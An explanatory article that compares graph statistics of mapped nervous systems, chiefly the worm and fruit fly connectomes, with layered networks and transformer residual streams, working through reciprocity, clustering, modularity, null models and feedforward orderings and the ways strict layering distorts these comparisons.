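# Residual streams and layered networks versus recurrent brain wiring: what graph statistics can and cannot compare

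## What are connectomes, layered networks, residual streams and graph communities?

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, or contacts, through which they signal to one another. Neuroscientists treat this map as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and describe it with statistics such as how often two neurons connect in both directions, how many steps separate a typical pair, and how cleanly the graph divides into groups. Researchers have computed the same statistics for artificial neural networks, including the transformers behind current language models. The results are hard to compare because engineers fix most of an artificial network's wiring before training, in patterns quite unlike those of nervous systems. A statistic may therefore differ between a brain and a language model for reasons unrelated to what either has learned.

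The first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, appeared about forty years ago. Researchers took a decade to make it, tracing neurons in felt-tip pen on printed electron-microscope images. In *Connectomes*, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) review the work since then, especially the connectomes of the complete central nervous systems of the larval and adult fruit fly. The adult fly's has about 400 times as many neurons as the worm's. Only partial maps exist for mice and humans. A connectome records which neurons form synapses with each other and how many, but not the neurons' activity. The number of synapses also does not translate directly into the strength of one neuron's effect on another.

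### Nodes, edges and loops

A graph consists of points, called nodes, and lines between them, called edges. In a connectome at the scale of single cells, a node is a neuron, and an edge represents one or more synapses from one neuron to another. An edge can have a weight and a direction (neuron A may signal to neuron B with or without B signalling back). In *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) use the number of synapses between two fly neurons as the weight. They drop every connection with fewer than five synapses because the software that detects synapses makes mistakes. In brain-imaging studies, a node is usually a whole region and an edge may be a bundle of nerve fibres.

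In *Complex network measures of brain connectivity*, the paper behind a widely used software toolbox, Rubinov and Sporns (2010) warn that even two brain networks generally cannot be compared quantitatively if their makers divided the brain into nodes differently.

A graph can be stored as an adjacency matrix A, a table with one row and one column per node. The entry Aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j and 0 otherwise. In a weighted graph, the entry is the edge's weight. The degree of node i, written kᵢ, is the number of edges it has. In a directed graph, each node has an in-degree, the number of edges arriving, and an out-degree, the number leaving.

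A path is a sequence of edges followed from node to node in the direction of the arrows, and a cycle is a path that returns to its start. A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a directed graph without cycles. Speidel, Takaguchi and Masuda (2015), in *Community detection in directed acyclic graphs*, equivalently describe a DAG as a graph whose nodes can be sorted into numbered layers so that no edge stays within a layer and all edges run in the same direction through the numbering. Citations between scientific papers are a familiar example, since a new paper can cite an old one but hardly ever the reverse. Edges in a DAG may skip layers. A layered network, as the term is used here, is a DAG in which each layer connects only to the next.

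### Three wirings on one drawing

A small example has six dots in three columns of two, with dots 1 and 2 on the left, 3 and 4 in the middle, and 5 and 6 on the right.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic kind of artificial neural network, is a layered network. It can be drawn with an arrow from each dot to both dots in the next column, which makes eight arrows, all pointing right. Each dot is a unit that multiplies every incoming value by the weight of its arrow, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights but does not add arrows, such as one from the right column back to the left or one between dots 3 and 4.

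The circuit becomes recurrent if we keep the eight arrows and add two that point left, from 5 to 3 and from 6 to 1. A signal can then go from 3 to 5 and back to 3, or around a longer loop from 1 to 3 to 6 and back to 1. A network is recurrent when a unit's output can later affect that same unit.

To draw a transformer, we can replace the arrows between the dots with one long horizontal line underneath them, running from left to right. Each dot, in numerical order, has a short arrow coming up from the line and, slightly further along, another going back down to it. The columns are now three successive blocks of the model. The odd-numbered dots are attention layers, and the even-numbered dots are MLPs, small perceptrons inside the larger model. No arrow runs directly from one dot to another, but whatever dot 1 adds to the line is still on it, mixed with later additions, when dots 2 to 6 take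 their inputs. We could therefore leave out the line and draw an arrow from every dot to every later dot, which gives 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 arrows. This second drawing is a component graph, in which the nodes are the parts of the transformer and the edges are all the possible influences of earlier parts on later ones. Both drawings accurately represent the same model, but their graph statistics are very different.

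### The residual stream

A language model receives its text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A step called embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. The model's blocks then modify the stream one after another, and a last step, the unembedding, converts the final vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

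*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual description of what happens in between. Each layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying the stream's vector by a matrix to get the layer's input. It then "writes" to the stream by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each copying information from the stream at one token position into the stream at another. An MLP layer works on each position separately. The stream itself computes nothing, and the paper describes it as a communication channel through which all layers interact.

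In symbols, if x(l) is the stream before block l and F is what the block computes from it, then

x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l)).

Each block has its own weights, so strictly there is a different function F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on for each. A block's function also has two stages: the attention layer adds its output, and the MLP then reads the sum. Written out, F(x) = A(x) + M(x + A(x)), where A is attention and M the MLP. (This leaves aside a rescaling step, layer normalisation, that comes before each reading.)

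In a plain stack of layers the rule would be x(l+1) = F(x(l)), and each layer's output would replace what came before. With the residual rule nothing is replaced. Applying it repeatedly gives

x(1) = x(0) + F₀(x(0)),

x(2) = x(0) + F₀(x(0)) + F₁(x(1)),

and in general x(l) = x(0) + F₀(x(0)) + F₁(x(1)) + … + Fₗ₋₁(x(l−1)).

The input to any block is the embedding plus the sum of all earlier blocks' outputs. For example, if the stream were a single number starting at 5, and the first two blocks added 2 and −3, the third block would receive 5 + 2 − 3 = 4. Later outputs also depend on earlier ones. In this example, the second block computed its −3 from an input of 7, which already included the first block's 2.

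The 2026 blog post *The hidden graphs behind residual connections* translates this sum into adjacency matrices. The nodes are the successive states of the network, with sources as rows and targets as columns. A plain stack has entries only in the cells just above the diagonal, because each state feeds only the next one. In a residual network, every cell above the diagonal has an entry. Both graphs are DAGs, but the plain stack is a chain, while the residual network is as dense as a DAG can be. The strength of each link depends on the trained matrices, whose products Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights.

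### The statistics

Two common statistics measure feedback. Reciprocity is the probability that node B connects back to node A if A connects to B. In the recurrent drawing above, two of the ten arrows (3 to 5 and 5 to 3) have a partner in the opposite direction, so the reciprocity is 2/10 = 0.2. A strongly connected component is a set of nodes, as large as possible, in which directed paths lead from each node to every other. Dots 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 form one. Dot 2 is a separate component because no arrow leads to it. All six dots form a weakly connected component, which means that paths link them all if the arrows' directions are ignored.

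Clustering and path length usually appear as a pair. The clustering coefficient of a node is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are also neighbours of each other,

Cᵢ = 2tᵢ / (kᵢ(kᵢ − 1)),

where tᵢ is the number of triangles through node i, and the clustering coefficient C of the graph is the average over nodes. A variant, transitivity, pools the counts for the whole graph before dividing: three times the number of triangles over the number of connected triples. In the recurrent drawing, without directions, the average is 0.28 and the transitivity 0.30. The gap is not always so small; Humphries and Gurney (2008), in *Network 'Small-World-Ness'*, note that in some networks the two differ by a factor of ten.

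Path length, L, is the number of edges on the shortest path between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. In the recurrent drawing, nine of the fifteen pairs of dots are direct neighbours and the other six are two steps apart, so L = (9 × 1 + 6 × 2)/15 = 1.4. If paths must follow the arrows, no path leads to dot 2, so the distance to it, and therefore the average, is infinite. For such graphs, Rubinov and Sporns recommend global efficiency, the average of one divided by the distance, which counts an unreachable pair as zero.

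A small-world graph has much more clustering than a random graph and paths about as short. Humphries and Gurney turned that description into a single number, the small-world index

S = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand),

where C_rand and L_rand come from a random graph with the same numbers of nodes and edges. They count a network as small-world if S is above 1. The index only means something for sparse graphs. When nearly every pair of nodes has an edge, C and L are both close to 1 in the real graph and in the random one, and S approaches 1 whatever the network does. Rubinov and Sporns add a complaint from the other side: very high clustering can push S above 1 even when the paths are long, so one should look at C and L separately as well.

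A rich club is a set of high-degree nodes that connect to one another more than their high degrees alone would lead one to expect. The rich-club coefficient is the density of edges among the nodes with degree above some threshold k,

φ(k) = 2E / (N(N − 1)),

with N the number of such nodes and E the number of edges between them. Four dots of the recurrent drawing have more than two neighbours (1, 3, 4 and 6), and five of the six possible edges among them exist, so φ(2) = 0.83, against a density of 0.6 for the drawing as a whole. That alone proves little. Nodes with many edges are bound to share some. The study *Genetic influences on hub connectivity of the human connectome* therefore compares φ with its average over 1,000 networks in which the edges are rewired at random and every node keeps its degree.

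Motifs are small wiring patterns, usually of two or three nodes, that researchers count across the whole graph and compare with the count in random graphs. Two three-node patterns come up often: the feedforward loop, in which A connects to B, B to C, and A also directly to C, and the three-node cycle, in which A connects to B, B to C, and C back to A. Despite its name, the feedforward loop contains no directed loop.

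### Communities, modularity and the null model

Community detection is the search for groups of nodes that are more strongly connected to each other than to the rest of the graph. Betzel (2020), in *Community detection in network neuroscience*, reports that such groups have turned up in nervous systems at every scale at which neuroscientists have looked, from the worm's neurons to regions of the human cortex. The most common score for a proposed division is modularity, Q. It is the share of edges that fall inside communities minus the share one would expect there by chance. For an undirected graph with m edges,

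Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ).

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of nodes. The factor δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 if i and j belong to the same community and 0 otherwise, so only pairs inside a community count.

The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the expected number of edges between nodes i and j under a null model, a randomised graph that keeps chosen properties of the real one, in this case each node's degree. To build it, we cut every edge in the middle, which leaves node i with kᵢ loose ends and the whole graph with 2m, and then join the ends at random. Each of node i's kᵢ ends meets an end of node j with probability of about kⱼ/2m, which gives about kᵢkⱼ/2m edges on average. The same formula works for a weighted graph if edge weights replace the ones in the adjacency matrix and summed weights replace degrees.

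The smallest case that has communities is two separate pairs of nodes, with a joined to b and c joined to d. There are m = 2 edges, so 2m = 4. Every node has degree 1, so the expected number of edges is 1/4 for every ordered pair, including a node paired with itself. The communities are {a, b} and {c, d}. In the first, (a, b) and (b, a) contribute 1 − 1/4 each, and (a, a) and (b, b) contribute −1/4 each, for a total of 1. The second community also contributes 1. Dividing the sum of 2 by 2m gives Q = 2/4 = 0.5.

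The same Q can be found more quickly from the share of edges that lie inside communities, which here is 1. Each community has half of the edge ends, so the share expected by chance is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.5. Q is the difference, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it falls short of 1 even though no edge connects the two communities. Putting all the nodes in one group always gives a Q of 0, and the wrong division here, {a, c} and {b, d}, gives −0.5. Larger graphs have too many possible divisions to try them all, so algorithms look for a high Q without any guarantee of finding the highest.

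Direction changes what counts as surprising. If node A sends many arrows and receives few, while B receives many and sends few, an arrow from A to B is only to be expected and an arrow from B to A is not. Leicht and Newman (2007), in *Community structure in directed networks*, built this into the expected term:

Q = (1/m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢ(in) kⱼ(out)/m) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ),

where Aᵢⱼ is now 1 for an arrow from j to i. They tested it on a random graph of 32 nodes in two groups, in which the only trace of the groups was that arrows between them mostly pointed one way. The undirected version of Q found nothing there. The directed version put 31 of the 32 nodes in the right group.

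Q depends on the null model as much as on the graph. Newman, in *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices*, argues that every method of finding communities assumes some null model, and that modularity at least makes that assumption explicit. Betzel notes that the standard null model, which joins the ends of edges at random, produces many long-distance connections. Most real connections in a brain are short, because the skull is small and long fibres need more resources, so the model is too lenient a baseline. DAGs have a similar problem, because the standard null models allow arrows in both directions between layers. Speidel and colleagues warn that Q may be large simply because the graph is a DAG and the random graphs it is compared with are not. Their null model keeps the order of the layers and expects zero edges against it.

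Some studies of artificial networks use a different score, the normalised cut or n-cut. For a division of the nodes into clusters X₁ to Xₖ it is

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ),

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave cluster i, and vol(Xᵢ), its volume, is the sum of its nodes' degrees, weighted if the graph is. Each term lies between 0 and 1, and low totals mean clean clusters. The two separate pairs score 0 with the right division. With the wrong one, both edges leave both clusters, each cluster has a volume of 2, and the n-cut is 2/2 + 2/2 = 2, the worst possible value for two clusters.

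Unlike the formula for Q, the formula for n-cut doesn't include an expected value, so the baseline has to be computed separately. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) represented trained perceptrons as undirected graphs, using the absolute value of each weight as the edge weight, and compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled at random within every layer. The copies keep the same layers and the same set of weights in each, so any remaining difference must come from how training arranged the weights. This makes the shuffled copies a much better baseline for a layered network than a null model that ignores layers.

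### Structural, functional and causal graphs

The formulas above can be applied to any table of numbers, whatever the edges represent. In a structural graph, the edges are physical connections or, in an artificial network, weights. In a functional graph, they are correlations between the activity of different parts. In a causal graph, they are measured effects of one part on another, which neuroscientists usually call effective connectivity.

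Anatomical, functional and causal graphs of the same system can differ. If neuron A drives both B and C, the activity of B and C will rise and fall together, and a functional graph will have an edge between them even if no synapse joins them. A causal graph made by stimulating B and recording C will not have that edge. Functional graphs are also symmetric when their edges are plain correlations. Rubinov and Sporns expect functional graphs to be denser than anatomical ones, and find path length hard to interpret in them because signals may not travel along a chain of correlations.

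*The hidden graphs behind residual connections* describes a structural, a functional and a causal graph of a transformer. The structural graph is the dense DAG of the unrolled sum. For the functional graph, the paper measures how similar the stream's vectors are at each pair of depths over many tokens. For the causal graph, it proposes altering the stream at one depth and recording the change at a later depth or in the final answer. A functional graph of a transformer and a structural graph of a fly brain may both yield a clustering coefficient, but the first measures clustering among similarities in activity and the second measures clustering among physical connections.

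Differences in size and density make even two structural graphs hard to compare. Rubinov and Sporns point out that the numbers of nodes and edges strongly influence many of these statistics, and Muldoon, Bridgeford and Bassett (2016), in *Small-World Propensity and Weighted Brain Networks*, make the same objection to the usual small-world measures. A brain and a transformer also differ in which arrows can exist. Within one pass through its layers, a transformer has a reciprocity of zero whether its weights are random or trained, because training changes the weights but not the direction of any arrow. Low reciprocity in that graph is therefore not evidence about learning. The same check applies to path length, clustering, rich clubs and Q, since these could also differ between a brain and a transformer even if neither had learned anything.

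## How recurrent are the nervous systems that have been mapped?

A transformer's graph has no loops by design, but nervous systems have no such constraint, so neuroscientists have to look for loops and count them. Their measures of recurrence in the fruit fly range from about 14%, the adult brain's reciprocity, to 93%, the share of that brain's neurons in its largest strongly connected component.

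### Loops in the larval brain

*The connectome of an insect brain* (Winding, Pedigo and colleagues, 2023) gives a count between these two. It maps the brain of a six-hour-old fruit fly larva, with 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses. A neuron usually receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends them along an axon. Two-thirds of the larva's synapses run from an axon to a dendrite, a quarter run from axon to axon, and the remaining 8% start at a dendrite. Winding and colleagues counted loops using only the axon-to-dendrite connections, whose effects neuroscientists understand best.

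The loops were traced with a simulation called a signal cascade. A signal starts at one neuron and spreads to the neurons it connects to, then to the neurons those connect to, and so on for up to five steps. The more synapses there are between two neurons, the more likely the signal is to pass. All the neurons it reaches are the first neuron's downstream partners. A new cascade then starts from each of these partners, and if at least one gets back to the first neuron within five steps, that neuron counts as recurrent. By this test, 41% of the brain's neurons are recurrent.

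The figure depends on these rules. The limit was five steps because that was the longest pathway that experiments had shown to work in the larva. Raising the limit or including the other kinds of connection could only add loops, since 63% of the dendrite-to-axon connections run opposite to an axon-to-dendrite connection between the same two neurons. But a loop of ten synapses counts as much as a direct connection back, although its effect on the first neuron may be slight.

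Loops are also far more common in some parts of the larva's brain than in others. For each neuron, Winding and colleagues computed the share of downstream partners that send a signal back. The average is 57% for the dopamine neurons that drive learning and 45% for the learning centre's output neurons. It is only 1.2% for projection neurons, which carry sensory signals deeper into the brain, and 0.1% for Kenyon cells, which encode stimuli in the learning centre. These two stages are nearly feedforward. Neurons that carry commands out of the brain can also take part in loops. Of those that descend to the nerve cord, 37% form synapses with other brain neurons on the way, probably giving those neurons a copy of the motor command.

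The same paper reports that every output neuron in the larva lies within three steps of a sensory neuron, but most also receive signals from the same sense along longer routes. Winding and colleagues liken these multilayer shortcuts to residual networks and to U-Nets, image-processing networks in which early layers connect directly to late ones. They suggest that shortcuts may increase what a brain can compute when it has too few neurons for many layers. The wiring does resemble these networks, but almost any random graph has paths of several lengths between two nodes, so such paths are weak evidence of a shared design.

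### The adult fly and the worm

Lin and colleagues computed standard graph statistics for the adult fly's brain, which has 127,978 neurons and 2,613,129 connections of at least five synapses each. Reciprocity is 0.138, so about one connection in seven is matched by one in the opposite direction. About 61% of the neurons have at least one two-way connection.

Lin and colleagues compared the brain with three random graphs to judge whether these values are high. An Erdős–Rényi graph has the same numbers of nodes and edges as the brain but joins every pair of nodes with equal probability. A configuration model also keeps each neuron's degree. A spatial model makes connections between nearby neurons more likely. The brain had higher reciprocity and more clustering than all three.

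The Erdős–Rényi graph is a weak baseline for reciprocity. In such a graph, the chance that a connection has a return partner equals the density, here 0.00016. The fly's reciprocity is 0.138, more than 800 times as high. Distance explains a little of the difference. Over 71% of the connections join neurons within 50 micrometres of each other, although fewer than 3% of all pairs are that close, so neurons this close connect with a probability of roughly 0.004. Even if every connection were between such neighbours, chance would produce a reciprocity of about 0.004, far below the fly's.

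The largest strongly connected component contains 93.3% of the neurons, and ignoring the direction of connections raises this only to 98.8%. Ignoring direction also shortens the average shortest path only from 4.42 steps to 3.91. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence of widespread recurrence, since a mostly feedforward network should have a smaller strongly connected component and longer directed paths.

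That is enough to rule out a DAG, in which every strongly connected component is a single node, but it is a poor measure of how much feedback there is. A directed chain of 100 nodes has 100 such components, and adding one arrow from the last node to the first merges them all into one. A random directed graph with the fly's average of about 20 outgoing connections per neuron would also have nearly all its nodes in one component. A deletion test by Lin and colleagues is more informative. They removed neurons, starting with the best connected, and the component split into two large parts, the left and right halves of the brain, only after about 60% of the neurons were gone, so the loops don't depend on a few hubs.

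The fly also has a rich club of 40,218 neurons, about 30% of the brain. Connections among its members are 5.4 times as dense as in the brain overall. Lin and colleagues set the boundary at a total degree of 37 and call the exact choice arbitrary. When they ranked neurons by outgoing connections alone, they found no rich club.

*C. elegans* is at the small end of the size range. The graph in *The hourglass organization of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* has 279 neurons and 2,194 connections, built from 6,393 chemical synapses. In the table below, the worm's density is calculated from the neuron and connection counts, and its rich club and small-world index are the values Lin and colleagues give for comparison.

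| | Adult fly brain | *C. elegans* |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 127,978 | 279 |
| Directed connections | 2,613,129 | 2,194 |
| Density | 0.00016 | 0.028 |
| Neurons in the rich club | 40,218 (about 30%) | 11 (4%) |
| Small-world index | 141 | 3.21 |

The gap between the two small-world indices looks dramatic, but it mostly reflects size. For the fly, the calculation is

S = (0.0463 / 0.0003) / (3.91 / 3.57) ≈ 141.

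The 0.0003 is the clustering coefficient of the Erdős–Rényi graph, which equals the graph's density when directions are ignored, so a sparse graph has a tiny denominator. The worm's graph is over 170 times as dense as the fly's, which alone could produce a larger gap than the one in the table. Lin and colleagues describe the clustering coefficients themselves, and the reciprocities, as comparable in the two animals. They urge caution about the difference in rich clubs because it is sensitive to the cutoff and to network size.

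The worm's reciprocity depends on what counts as an edge. Besides the chemical synapses, 514 pairs of neurons share gap junctions, electrical contacts that can carry signals both ways, so each pair counts as a two-neuron loop. Including them adds at most 1,028 directed edges to the graph, each matched by one in the opposite direction. This raises reciprocity to at least 1,028/3,222, or 0.32, regardless of how the chemical synapses are arranged. The fly graphs do not include gap junctions.

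### Loops through the nerve cord and the body

The graph that Lin and colleagues analysed covers only the brain. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps an adult female fly's brain together with her ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord. About 1,300 descending and 1,800 ascending neurons connect the two. Bates and colleagues used a linear model of how signals spread through the connections to estimate the influence of any neuron on any other.

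They found that the strongest influences on motor neurons, and on neurons that control glands and internal organs, generally come from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. They describe these circuits as local feedback loops. Part of such a loop lies outside the connectome. A motor neuron moves a leg, the movement stimulates sensory neurons in the leg, and these affect the motor neuron. The map of synapses contains only the path from sensory neuron to motor neuron, which could be entirely feedforward. In that case, the loop would not affect reciprocity or the size of a strongly connected component.

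Ascending and descending neurons link these local circuits into what Bates and colleagues call behaviour-centric modules, for activities such as escape, feeding and walking. They describe brain regions involved in learning and navigation as supervising the modules, but these regions are not essential for action. The modules group neurons by their associated behaviour, which is a different criterion from a high Q.

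Long-range feedback can occur without two-way pairs. Winding and colleagues found no descending and ascending neurons in the larva that connected to each other. They found zigzags, in which a descending neuron connects to an ascending neuron that connects to a different descending neuron. In one case, the first descending neuron makes the larva stop and the second makes it back up, two actions that often occur in sequence.

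### Layers in the octopus and the fly's eye

Some circuits, such as the octopus's vertical lobe, which has a role in memory, come much closer to a layered network. *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe* reports only four connections that run against the general direction of the reconstructed circuit, each of them half of a two-way pair. The researchers compared the circuit with 10,000 random versions that kept the same neurons and synapses but randomised the direction of each synapse. So few backward connections were unlikely in these versions (p < 0.05).

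The best-known example is the fly's optic lobe, the part of the brain behind each eye. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* (Matsliah, Yu and colleagues, 2024) sorts about 38,500 neurons of the right optic lobe into 227 types. The eye has roughly 800 facets, each with its own column of neurons behind it, and many types have one cell per column. For instance, the pathway from photoreceptors to L1 cells to Mi1 cells repeats about 800 times.

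A convolutional network, the standard artificial network for images, works in a similar way. It applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image, and the results for all positions form a feature map. In the fly, the cells of one type correspond to a feature map. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* treats the average wiring between two types as a kernel. Matsliah and colleagues call the optic lobe "as literal an implementation of a convolutional net as one could ever expect" from biology. The optic lobe's connections with the central brain also run mostly one way: about 3,900 neurons project from the right optic lobe to the central brain, and about 250 project in the other direction.

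A convolutional network repeats the same wiring across positions, and that wiring can include loops. Matsliah and colleagues trace one in the fly that runs from L3 to Mi9, Mi10 and Lawf1 and back to L3. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes an artificial network built from the wiring of 64 cell types, with the same weights in each of 721 columns. This network is both convolutional and recurrent. The fly's circuit strongly resembles a trained convolutional network, but its weights may arise without much training. Flies raised in darkness show only subtle changes in visual behaviour, so Matsliah and colleagues suspect that visual experience has little role in forming the circuit.

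Borst (2024), in *Connectivity Matrix Seriation via Relaxation*, measured feedback in a single column of the optic lobe, a circuit known for its layers. He took 65 neurons and kept the 187 connections that passed a threshold of four synapses. An algorithm arranged the neurons in a line to minimize the number of connections pointing backward. The best of 1,000 attempts left 30 backward connections (16%), so the circuit is well short of a DAG. No order could leave fewer than 25 (13%), because 25 pairs of neurons connect in both directions and one connection in each pair must point backward.

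### Putting the whole brain in order

The FlyWire project, which produced the adult fly's connectome, set the same problem for the entire brain in a public competition called *Feedforward Sort with Minimum Feedback*. Entrants had to number the neurons so that as many synapses as possible ran from a lower number to a higher one. In the benchmark order, 69% of the synapses ran forward. The best entry, from June 2025, raised this to 84.6% (35,462,925 of 41,912,141), leaving 15.4%, or about 6.4 million synapses, running backward.

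The true minimum may be a little lower. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known method can guarantee it in reasonable time for a graph of this size. Vahidi (2025), in *Feedforward Ordering in Neural Connectomes via Feedback Arc Minimization*, started by repeatedly picking the neuron with the highest ratio of outgoing to incoming synapses. This reached 75.2%, and several rounds of local reordering raised it to 84.6%. Bader, Ellis-Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *Rocket-Crane Algorithm for the Feedback Arc Set Problem*, reached almost the same figure with a different method, whose last 1.7 percentage points took about 20 days of computation. The similar results suggest, but do not prove, that little further improvement is possible.

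Here too, some connections must run backward however the neurons are ordered, because 13.8% of the connections in the graph that Lin and colleagues used have a partner in the opposite direction. At least half of those, or 6.9% of all connections, must run backward. The 15.4% is a share of synapses and comes from a graph with a different threshold, so the true minimum for either connections or synapses need not lie between the two figures.

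This result does not show that the fly's brain is 85% feedforward, partly because the baseline is too low. Bader and colleagues compare their result with a random order of the same graph, which puts about half the weight forward. The best order of a random graph puts more than half forward. Even in a cycle of three nodes, which is as recurrent as three arrows can be, the best order puts two of the arrows forward. A fair test would apply the same optimisation to randomised versions of the connectome, as the octopus study did with its much smaller circuit.

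The best order can also count connections as forward when they run back toward the senses. Suppose a neuron that relays sensory signals sends 10 synapses to a neighbour, and the neighbour sends 30 back to regulate it. Anatomists would call the 30 feedback, but the best order puts the neighbour first and counts them as forward. Something similar happened in Borst's column. His method gave every connection equal weight, and in 94% of the attempts it classed the connection from L1 to Mi1 as backward. That connection has 136 synapses and is one of the main routes by which signals from the eye enter the brain.

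This helps to reconcile the 85% with *The Connectome and the Quest for the Functional Logic* (2026), a review of the first stages of the fly's olfactory system, which finds "a thin feedforward backbone wrapped in a much heavier layer of feedback" at every stage. The review defines the backbone by the route from the sense organ inward, whereas the sorting algorithms may choose any order that reduces the number of backward synapses. Most neurons can also be in loops even when few synapses run backward. In the competition's graph, 92.8% of the neurons belong to one strongly connected component.

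### What a map of synapses leaves out

All these figures use the number of synapses to measure the strength of a connection, or at least to decide whether one exists. Winding and colleagues argue that this is justified because synapse counts accurately predict the area of contact between two neurons. The model by Lappalainen and colleagues relies less on counts. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell, which detects motion, are twice as strong as five, but five synapses from a different type of cell to T4 may be stronger or weaker than five from Mi1. The researchers had no measurements of the strength of a single synapse for each pair of types, so they found it by training the model to detect motion.

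Trained models with the fly's wiring correctly predicted whether cells respond more to light increasing or decreasing, for all 32 cell types where experiments had established this. Models with the same wiring but random connection strengths were also fairly accurate on this, but were poor at predicting which cells respond to which direction of motion. Two circuits with identical graph statistics can therefore behave differently.

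Researchers usually have to infer whether a synapse excites or inhibits, too. Lin and colleagues used software that predicts from electron-microscope images which transmitter, or signaling chemical, each neuron releases. Acetylcholine excites and GABA inhibits. Glutamate can do either, but in the fly's brain it mostly seems to inhibit. Reciprocity and clustering don't distinguish excitation from inhibition, which is a serious omission for loops, because two neurons that excite each other can sustain their activity, while an excitatory neuron paired with an inhibitory one tends to damp it. Lin and colleagues found that excitatory-inhibitory pairs, mostly acetylcholine with GABA, are the most common two-way connections in the fly, and that mutually exciting pairs are rarer than expected.

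Errors in detecting synapses can create feedback that isn't there. Matsliah and colleagues point out that a strong connection from neuron A to neuron B implies a large area of contact, where the software has more chances to detect a false synapse from B to A. They discarded the few outgoing synapses detected in T1 cells because earlier work had shown that these cells have none. Requiring a minimum number of synapses per connection removes many such errors, along with some real connections. In the larva, two-thirds of all connections consist of only one or two synapses, and most of these do not recur between the matching neurons on the other side of the brain. Lin and colleagues found that changing the minimum made no significant difference to reciprocity or clustering in the adult fly, so their conclusions about those two statistics are fairly safe.

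The choice of reconstruction method matters more. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares versions of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Four came from different flies. For five more, the fly stayed the same and only one step of the reconstruction changed, such as the software that detects synapses. The circuits all have 409 to 434 neurons, but the number of connections ranges from 15,440 to 28,942. Changing the reconstruction made about as much difference as changing the fly. Since density affects most graph statistics, a small difference between two connectomes may reflect the software. The brain-and-cord map is also incomplete. Bates and colleagues could assign both ends to identified cells for only 18% of synapses, although the connections between known cell types agree well with earlier maps.

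Some influences on neurons do not appear as edges in the graph. Kyllmann and Keesey list neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how whole groups of neurons respond, as well as changes in synapses over time and the effects of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Many of these could carry feedback. The measured amount of recurrence could therefore be too high because of false synapses or too low because the graph omits these influences.

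### Is the difference one of degree or of kind?

Borst explains why a loop matters to a circuit's behaviour. Take two neurons whose activities x and y each fade with the time constant τ, where x drives y with strength a and y drives x with strength b:

τ dx/dt = −x + b·y,

τ dy/dt = −y + a·x.

Activity in this pair decays at two rates, (1 − √(ab))/τ and (1 + √(ab))/τ. Without feedback, b is 0 and both rates equal 1/τ, however strong a is. With a = b = 0.9, the slower rate is 0.1/τ, so activity lasts ten times as long as in either neuron alone. Borst notes that such loops can extend a circuit's time scale by orders of magnitude, making them a possible basis for working memory.

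The pair's dynamics also depend on the values of a and b, which the arrows in a graph leave out. If a is 0.9 but b is only 0.01, the slow time constant is about 1.1τ, and the loop hardly matters. If b is −0.9, the square root becomes imaginary, and the pair oscillates while its activity fades at the ordinary rate 1/τ. All three circuits have a reciprocity of 1 and a single strongly connected component.

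In every nervous system described here, including the octopus's vertical lobe with its four backward connections, a signal can return to where it started, which is impossible in a layered network or in one pass through a transformer. This is a difference of kind, but a network needs very little feedback to count as recurrent by this test. The amount and strength of feedback vary by degree, and on that scale the Kenyon cells of a fly larva are closer to a layered network than to the dopamine neurons in the same learning centre.

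Reciprocity can therefore be useful for comparing two brain regions, or a brain with an artificial network that allows loops, but not for comparing a brain with a feedforward network.

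## How does strict layering distort graph statistics and community detection?

Strict layering fixes several graph statistics besides reciprocity. Because each layer connects only to the next, the values below hold for any layer widths and any learned weights.

| Statistic | Value in any layered network | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 0 | No arrow points back to an earlier layer |
| Largest strongly connected component | One node | No path returns to its start |
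| Triangles, clustering coefficient, transitivity | 0 | Two neighbours of a unit are never neighbours of each other |
| Small-world index | 0 | Its numerator contains the clustering coefficient |
| Feedforward loops | 0 | The direct arrow from A to C would have to skip a layer |
| Eigenvalues of the directed adjacency matrix | All 0 | No path is longer than the number of gaps between layers |
| End of a random walk along the arrows | Output layer | No arrow leaves it |

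The missing triangles matter most for comparisons with brains. A unit in layer 5 has neighbours only in layers 4 and 6, and no two of those neighbours connect to each other, so the clustering coefficient is zero even when the direction of connections is ignored. The small-world index is therefore 0 for every multilayer perceptron, trained or not, whereas it is above 1 for both the worm and the fly. A single skip connection is enough to create triangles. In the six-dot perceptron described earlier, an extra arrow from dot 1 to dot 5 completes two, one through dot 3 and one through dot 4.

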